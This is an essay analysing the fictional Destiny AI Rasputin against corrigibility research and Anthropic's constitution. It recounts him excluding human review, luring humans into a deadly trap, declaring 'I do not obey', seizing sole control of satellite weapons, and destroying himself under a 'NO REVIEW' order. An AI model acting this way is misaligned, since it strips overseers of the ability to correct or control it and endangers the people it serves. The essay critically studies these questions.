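Rasputin made the Exo Felwinter to live among people on his behalf. He code-named the project SIDDHARTHA GOLEM, after the prince who left his palace and became the Buddha, and the artificial man of Jewish legend. The order in *The Liar* gives its purpose as "to assess integrity of moral structures". Rasputin apparently wanted to test his own morals against human life. People are supposed to review any results that don't meet his criteria, "unless tactical morality is built at MIDNIGHT", the setting under which they would most need that check on his morals.

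The Exo dies in the Collapse and lies in a ruined library until a Ghost revives him. He remembers nothing, and the Ghost tells him that his name is Felwinter. Minutes later, falling Warsats crush the library. Over the following days, more Warsats kill him repeatedly, and his Ghost, whom he names Felspring, revives him each time. On the road, some thirty armed robots ambush him and another traveler. The robots' markings identify the attacker as Rasputin, whom Felwinter has never heard of.

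Rasputin first tries to recover his agent. His log lists a failed remote seizure and two failed attempts to inject something into the Exo's mind and body. He then invokes ABSALOM KNIFE, named after King David's rebellious son. He has some reason to worry, because the Traveler's power, which he doesn't understand, now animates an agent who can open his bunkers by touching a panel. But he seems possessive as well as afraid. In the poem about Felwinter, he calls the revival "The Traveler's theft" and insists "You are mine, you cannot be yours!"

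To escape the attacks, Felwinter takes a mountain from a local warlord by destroying the man's Ghost and pushing him off the edge. A villager named Aarthi brings him tribute every month. He keeps telling her that he is no warlord, and she tells him he could use what he knows about the Golden Age to help people. After she stops coming, he and Felspring search the bunkers for the technology behind that age, where they learn what he is.

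Felwinter joins the Iron Lords, a band of revived warriors who break the power of the warlords and help found the Last City. They are looking for SIVA, a nanotechnology that can rebuild matter. When Felwinter and Felspring find its location, Site 6, she thinks it was far too easy and that Rasputin let them find it. Felwinter disagrees. He tells the other Lords that Rasputin's main purpose is to protect humanity, so "He'll listen." Lady Jolder thinks a computer will follow its program however good their arguments are. Neither considers that Rasputin has canceled his purpose of protecting humanity.

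At Site 6, Felwinter tries to explain that the Iron Lords come in peace, but Rasputin attacks with full force, according to Destinypedia's *Felwinter*. SIVA takes over the Lords' weapons and armor and turns them against each other. In Ishtar Collective's *The Plaguelands*, Saladin recalls that Jolder sealed the chamber with the others inside so that SIVA couldn't escape. Eight of the ten founding Lords die, along with hundreds of their followers.

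Felspring was right. In the 2020 quest, transcribed by Ishtar Collective, Ana finds a record that Rasputin had given SIVA new instructions long before the Lords arrived and was using it, in her words, "as… bait". In another of the archive's transcripts, Rasputin then tells the story himself, as a tale about a tyrant who "used his son's love of the people against him" and wept when it was over. Fear of one compromised agent might explain the hunt for Felwinter, but it's a poor excuse for luring in the people who were rebuilding humanity's defenses.

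### Who can end the emergency

The last of the three orders is Rasputin's log of that day, and Bungie published it in the first game, before the story of the trap. Read by itself, it looks like a response to burglars. Unauthorized access at a console cancels YUGA SUNDOWN and wakes him. He detects beings with the Traveler's energy and checks on the state of the world. Then he puts three questions to himself:

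- Resume protecting the population? No.
- Reset moral structures? No.
- Activate a defense routine called AURORA RETROFLEX? Yes.

He authorizes SIVA, again excludes human review, and orders his machines to "REPLICATE. ELIMINATE. IMMUNIZE." After the fight, he goes back to watching in silence.

His own checks give him little reason to refuse. He finds no SKYSHOCK event, so the threat that drove him into hiding is apparently absent. He also rates civilization "nominal", which means "within expected limits" to an engineer but can mean "in name only" in everyday English. On the first reading the emergency is over, and on the second the survivors badly need protection, so neither supports doing nothing for them. He might fear that the Black Fleet will return, as it eventually does, but that would be a better reason to help the Iron Lords than to kill them.

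This counts against the idea that he was saving his forces for humanity. He does arm the Guardians much later, after enemies have repeatedly broken into his bunker, but Destinypedia describes the program as a way to use them for his own defense while MIDNIGHT EXIGENT continues.

People have some control over whether Rasputin is awake, since an intruder at a console can rouse him, but none over his moral setting. He adopts MIDNIGHT EXIGENT on his own authority, with no time limit, and under the new rules he alone decides whether to leave it. In the Roman Republic, by contrast, a consul normally named the dictator, who could not appoint himself, and the office lapsed after six months at most.

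Clovis Bray couldn't have copied that exactly. A catastrophe on this scale might kill everyone with the authority to end the emergency, and a fixed time limit might have brought Rasputin out of hiding while the Black Fleet was still there. A better rule would have automatically restored his duty to protect people once the threat was gone. That rule would have applied on the day he woke, before he turned SIVA on the Iron Lords, but only if his makers had also stopped him from rewriting it.

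## From independence to self-destruction: who commands the weapons

Once Guardians discover that Rasputin has survived, the Vanguard, their leaders in the Last City, hope to recruit him. He rebuffs them and, according to Destinypedia, dismembers a scouting team. He explains his attitude in a 2015 Grimoire card, also transcribed on Destinypedia. He tells a visitor who can apparently step between worlds that the morality of obedience is worse than any government, because governments use violence but obedience corrupts the will. "I do not obey," he says. "My will is pure. I will win." He adds that the lives of people and even of whole planets have "no importance in relation to the general development".

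The lines on obedience sound like Leo Tolstoy. In *The Kingdom of God Is Within You* (1894), he argued that governments depend on violence and can use it only because they train people to obey against their consciences. Bungie's writers certainly knew his work, since Rasputin's log of the Iron Lords' deaths ends with a line from *Anna Karenina* about being unable to live without knowing what one is. They probably had Tolstoy in mind here too, but it is uncertain whether they adapted a particular passage.

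Tolstoy wanted soldiers to disobey so that they would stop killing, but Rasputin's disobedience leaves him free to kill without orders. He is still open to cooperation, and in the same speech he asks the visitor to help him win.

### The declaration of 2018

Rasputin gets help in Warmind, a 2018 expansion to Destiny 2. On Mars, a giant worm god named Xol is tearing apart the AI's neural network. Ana Bray, who once taught Rasputin, wants to overload his core and use the energy to charge a javelin that can kill Xol. Zavala, the Vanguard's commander, accepts the plan: "I'll never trust Rasputin, but we'll need every weapon we have". The scene is in Ishtar Collective's *Will of the Thousands*.

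During the fight, the player's Guardian knocks out a "Neural Net Inhibitor". This raises the core's power and makes the network go "crazy", as Ana puts it, until she stabilizes it. The name suggests that the inhibitor restrained Rasputin's mind, but nobody in the scene connects its loss with what he does next.

After Xol dies, Rasputin admits Ana, Zavala and the Guardian to his core and speaks in Russian, which Ana translates. He complains that the Bray family shaped him into a savior and that the Vanguard wanted to use him as "a primitive weapon". He says he will now defend humanity "on my own terms". Outside, he is already launching a new network of Warsats under his sole control.

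Rasputin in effect takes up the duty to protect people that he refused when the Iron Lords woke him. He does so by his own choice, just as he dropped it, and nobody can make him keep it.

Zavala asks, "What have we done?" In a line Destinypedia quotes, he objects that Rasputin judges human existence by ruthless calculations and "we don't even know what the goal is". Ana answers that "we've got this" and puts her hand on a terminal, which displays her old company ID. She later tells the Guardian that any rational person would be afraid, but that she isn't, and that she is certain they can face whatever comes next together.

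Zavala has the better argument because it doesn't require Rasputin to be hostile. Not knowing Rasputin's goal is reason enough not to give anyone sole control of such an arsenal. Ana probably understands Rasputin better than anyone alive, but she has lost her memories of the years when she taught him. The terminal recognizes her, but that doesn't mean she can overrule him. But Zavala had nothing better to offer. He needed the weapon, and he helped save it without first settling who would control it.

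### Two tests in 2020

Before the Black Fleet returns, Osiris enters Rasputin's core with a rifle. In Ishtar Collective's *Osiris confronts the Warmind*, he calls Rasputin a thug, a murderer and a betrayer, and asks, "Where do you stand?" According to Destinypedia, Rasputin replies with the coordinates of a strange signal near the edge of the solar system, and Osiris is satisfied enough to investigate it.

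The remnants of an invading army, the Red Legion, then put their giant warship, the Almighty, on a collision course with the Last City. Only Rasputin has weapons that can stop it, but Guardians must first reopen and defend his bunkers. Zavala questions whether Rasputin understands the stakes. Rasputin shows him how close the Black Fleet is, and Zavala promises him the City's resources for the coming war if he destroys the Almighty. The Warsats bombard the ship for an hour, in full view of the City, until a shot reaches its core. The wreckage falls in the nearby mountains.

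Zavala now accepts Rasputin as an ally. The success is good evidence that Rasputin is powerful and willing to cooperate, but it doesn't show whether he would defer, because he and the City wanted the same thing. To test that, Zavala would have had to tell Rasputin to hold fire when Rasputin wanted to shoot.

Days later the Black Fleet arrives. Ishtar Collective's *Season of Arrivals Opening Cinematic* describes Rasputin and Ana watching a hologram of one of the fleet's ships, a black pyramid, as it approaches Jupiter's moon Io. Rasputin attacks, and the pyramid vanishes from the hologram for a moment, then reappears and shuts him down.

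Ana saves what is left of him in an engram, a container for encoded data, and spends two years trying to load it into an Exo body. Meanwhile, according to Ishtar Collective, his weapons have no commander and are open to anyone who can reach them. His insistence on sole control makes this worse, because if the Vanguard had shared command of the Warsats, it might have been able to secure them after he fell.

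### Season of the Seraph

Season of the Seraph, which ran from December 2022 to February 2023, is about the contest for Rasputin's weapons. The alien Hive worship a war god called Xivu Arath, whose troops are breaking into his bunkers. Eramis, an Eliksni leader, has joined Xivu Arath's side, and both serve the Witness, who commands the Black Fleet.

Rasputin's maker, Clovis Bray, is the first person to come close to taking the network. Clovis, who is Ana's grandfather and the founder of the company, survives as an AI copy. Osiris suggests asking him to repair Rasputin. Clovis installs himself in the Exo body meant for Rasputin and sends the Guardian to collect data from the subminds. His real plan is to upload himself into the Warsat network. Ana drives him out of the body and puts Rasputin in. According to Ishtar Collective's overview, she deleted Clovis, but Rasputin reports that he is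 confined to his old facility on Europa.

Rasputin can now speak to people directly, and he begins by judging himself. He has absorbed the memories of Felwinter, the Exo he killed. In Ishtar Collective's *The H.E.L.M., The Moon's Orbit*, he says that he sees what Felwinter saw, "a tyrant who squandered a power that could have saved the world", and he can't say that Felwinter was wrong.

This may be sincere, but it comes from a change in Rasputin's personality as well as from reflection. In a debriefing in Ishtar Collective's *More Than a Weapon V*, he explains that his subminds developed separately for a long time and that reabsorbing them "has altered my own personality matrix". People have therefore changed his values from outside, perhaps for the first time since Ana taught him. They did it by accident while trying to get a working Warmind, and he doesn't object, telling the Guardian to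 keep the data coming.

His plans for the weapons change more slowly. He resented the Vanguard for trying to wield him, but in another conversation in Ishtar Collective's *More Than a Weapon V*, he promises that the Warsats will soon be "humanity's to wield". He still expects to choose the targets, though. He calls himself humanity's war god, different from Xivu Arath because he doesn't fight for the sake of fighting. In Ishtar Collective's *More Than a Weapon VI*, he says that once the Warsats are under "our control", "I will lay waste to the Wrathborn", Xivu Arath's soldiers.

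Then Mara Sov, queen of a people called the Awoken, warns the Vanguard that Xivu Arath wants Rasputin to bombard her troops. Xivu Arath is a war god, and slaughter is tribute to her even when the dead are her own soldiers. The bombardment would give her enough power to open a portal and invade Earth.

He takes the warning seriously. In a later conversation in Ishtar Collective's *More Than a Weapon VI*, he recalls fighting the Hive on Mars by meeting resistance with ever more force, and wonders if he was already helping her then. He asks what purpose he serves if his actions endanger humanity, and whether he can find any solution "without mass destruction". He says he has never had to make this calculation, and that the Guardian should follow the Vanguard's directions while he works on it.

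This is the closest Rasputin comes to deference in these conversations. He drops a plan because of what others have told him and lets human leaders take over, but only "in the interim". He says he will be in touch if and when he has determined the next objective.

By this time Zavala has changed his mind too. In Ishtar Collective's *Spirit of the Warmind*, the empress Caiatl, an ally, asks him why he entrusts orbital artillery to a machine. She says a warrior has to bleed before spilling another's blood, and must know how much is lost in defeat. In the continuation on light.gg, she asks if the Warmind can understand such things, and Zavala says yes, "to his own surprise". Rasputin has lost a war and mourns Felwinter as a son, so her objection is weaker than it sounds. Zavala's own objection from 2018 is harder to answer, because a commander who understands loss can still have the wrong goal.

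### The last decision

Seraph Station, in orbit above Earth, gives access to the Warsats. The Guardian has planted a virus there as a way back in, but Eramis finds and purges it, then takes control. She prepares to carry out ABHORRENT IMPERATIVE, Rasputin's old plan to shoot the Traveler if it tried to leave, but she aims to destroy the Traveler for the Witness. Rasputin's long list of conditions apparently does not stop her.

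TechRaptor's *Destiny 2 Season of the Seraph Prepares for the End* (2023) calls the situation "lose-lose". If the defenders leave the network alone, an enemy will use it, and if they fire it at their enemies, Xivu Arath wins.

Rasputin proposes to destroy the network and himself with it. According to PC Gamer's summary, he reasons that he is such a dangerous weapon that his existence alone threatens humanity. He may have had the idea for some time. Before the final mission came out, PCGamesN's *Destiny 2 lore tease hints at major character's possible demise* reported on a poem about his death and a recording in which he thanks Ana and mentions "the time of our final calculus".

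Sources disagree on whether Ana consents. PC Gamer reports that the mission goes ahead despite her protests, and The Loadout's *Destiny 2 Final Dawn quest guide and walkthrough* describes her and Rasputin arguing. Gamepur reports that they agree on the upload and the self-destruction. Most likely she argues and then gives in, since she goes on to help. The Vanguard's position is less clear, but allied fleets fight around the station during the mission, so Rasputin is hardly acting in secret.

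Rasputin can't carry out the plan by himself. In Destinypedia's *ABHORRENT IMPERATIVE (mission)*, the Guardian fights through to the station's bridge and installs his Pillory Engram by hand. The engram shares its name with the stations his makers built to hold him. Ana disconnects him, and he destroys the Warsats and himself at the last second.

He leaves behind a formal order, the last text in the book of poems transcribed by Destinypedia. Like many of his orders, it is in code, but its conditions are fairly clear. It applies if he has lost control of the network, the threat comes from within, and his chance of regaining control is "below ABSOLUTE", meaning anything short of certain. His plan to shoot the Traveler also had a low threshold, but it put everyone else's protector at risk, while this order gives up his own life and power.

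This order also carries the marking "NO REVIEW".

The Traveler, meanwhile, has left Earth's atmosphere and seems to be fleeing. ABHORRENT IMPERATIVE was meant to prevent this, but Rasputin lets the Traveler go. It stops in high orbit anyway, either because it has decided to stay or because, as the Witness tells Eramis, it has nowhere else to run. PC Gamer suggests that the Traveler knew it was in danger, in which case the plan to stop it from leaving drove it away.

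In a prerecorded message, transcribed in Ishtar Collective's *Exo Frame*, Rasputin says that humanity no longer needs a Warmind, "Not when you have each other." He also passes on what he knows about the hidden city on Neptune. Ishtar Collective's *III. Legacy* mentions the remains of thousands of his Warsats and unfinished prototype weapons. Ana prefers to remember him by Archie, a robot dog who carries a small fragment of him and was not built for war.

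### What critics made of it

Both TechRaptor and PC Gamer admired the ending. TechRaptor's reviewer, Tyler Chancey, found it emotionally powerful and credited Ana's compassion with changing Rasputin from a cold intelligence into someone who doubts and cares. He also liked how the final battle, with old allies arriving from all sides, confirmed Rasputin's parting words.

PC Gamer's Tim Clark was just as enthusiastic, but thought it a bit odd to spend a whole season restoring a character only to destroy him. He also said the plot had become "warped" around someone who could in theory obliterate any threat with his satellites. That gave Bungie's writers a practical reason to remove Rasputin, unrelated to AI or to anything he might have concluded about himself.

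### Deference or one more decision of his own

In 2018, Rasputin lacks what AI researchers call corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such an AI should tolerate or assist attempts to change it or shut it down, and should not deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. A new Warsat network under Rasputin's sole control plainly fails the last requirement.

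Rasputin's death is a harder case because corrigibility is about how an AI responds to other people's decisions, and nobody has asked him to shut down. He is open with Ana and accepts help, but the person closest to him wants him to live. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI to have no motive to cause or prevent its own shutdown, so self-destruction alone is not a sign of corrigibility.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has an incentive to let a person decide. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or block its action. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human knows which case it is and blocks the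 harmful one. The robot gains nothing by waiting if it is already certain of the action's value, and it may do better to ignore the human if they are likely to choose badly.

When Rasputin announces "I have no equal," he is like the robot that sees no point in waiting for others to decide. After Mara Sov's warning he is uncertain, and he lets others decide for a while. When the question is whether he must die, he has a reason to discount Ana's opinion, because she loves him and might object whether or not his death was necessary. Her possible bias would have been a good reason to ask the Vanguard as well.

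Rasputin therefore chose to destroy himself, but people could have stopped him. The plan would have failed if the Guardian had refused to carry the engram. The Iron Lords and the passengers on the Titan shuttle had no such chance to stop him.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic tells its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. When this conflicts with their other aims, it should generally come first, even ahead of their other ethical judgments. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it, and people can't yet verify which models deserve more freedom. Claude may disagree and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage or resist shutdown to get its way. It also shouldn't seek unauthorized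 power or take drastic steps that the people it answers to would forbid if asked. Rasputin's 2018 declaration breaks the rule on power. Whether his self-destruction breaks the rule on drastic steps depends on whether he answers to Ana, who would have forbidden it, or to the Vanguard, who might not have.

One objection is that a deferential AI is only as good as whoever controls it. Rasputin's creator, Clovis Bray, wants the arsenal for himself, and the Warsats, which simply obey, are about to shoot the Traveler for Eramis. Anthropic answers that oversight has to be legitimate. If someone steals the model, for instance, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it still shouldn't deceive anyone or resist being shut down.

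Refusing to help works when the thief needs the AI's cooperation. Eramis already had the network, so she would have fired even if Rasputin had refused to help her. But he didn't have to act alone to stop her. He could tell people what he knew, propose a plan and leave them able to refuse it. He did roughly that, except that his final order included "NO REVIEW".

The constitution also acknowledges that, even with this answer, deference will sometimes do harm, when an AI with good values is right and its overseers are wrong. Anthropic accepts this because an AI with bad values could be just as sure of itself, and nobody can yet reliably tell the two apart. Rasputin was sure enough to exclude human review when he turned SIVA on the Iron Lords, and he later regretted it.
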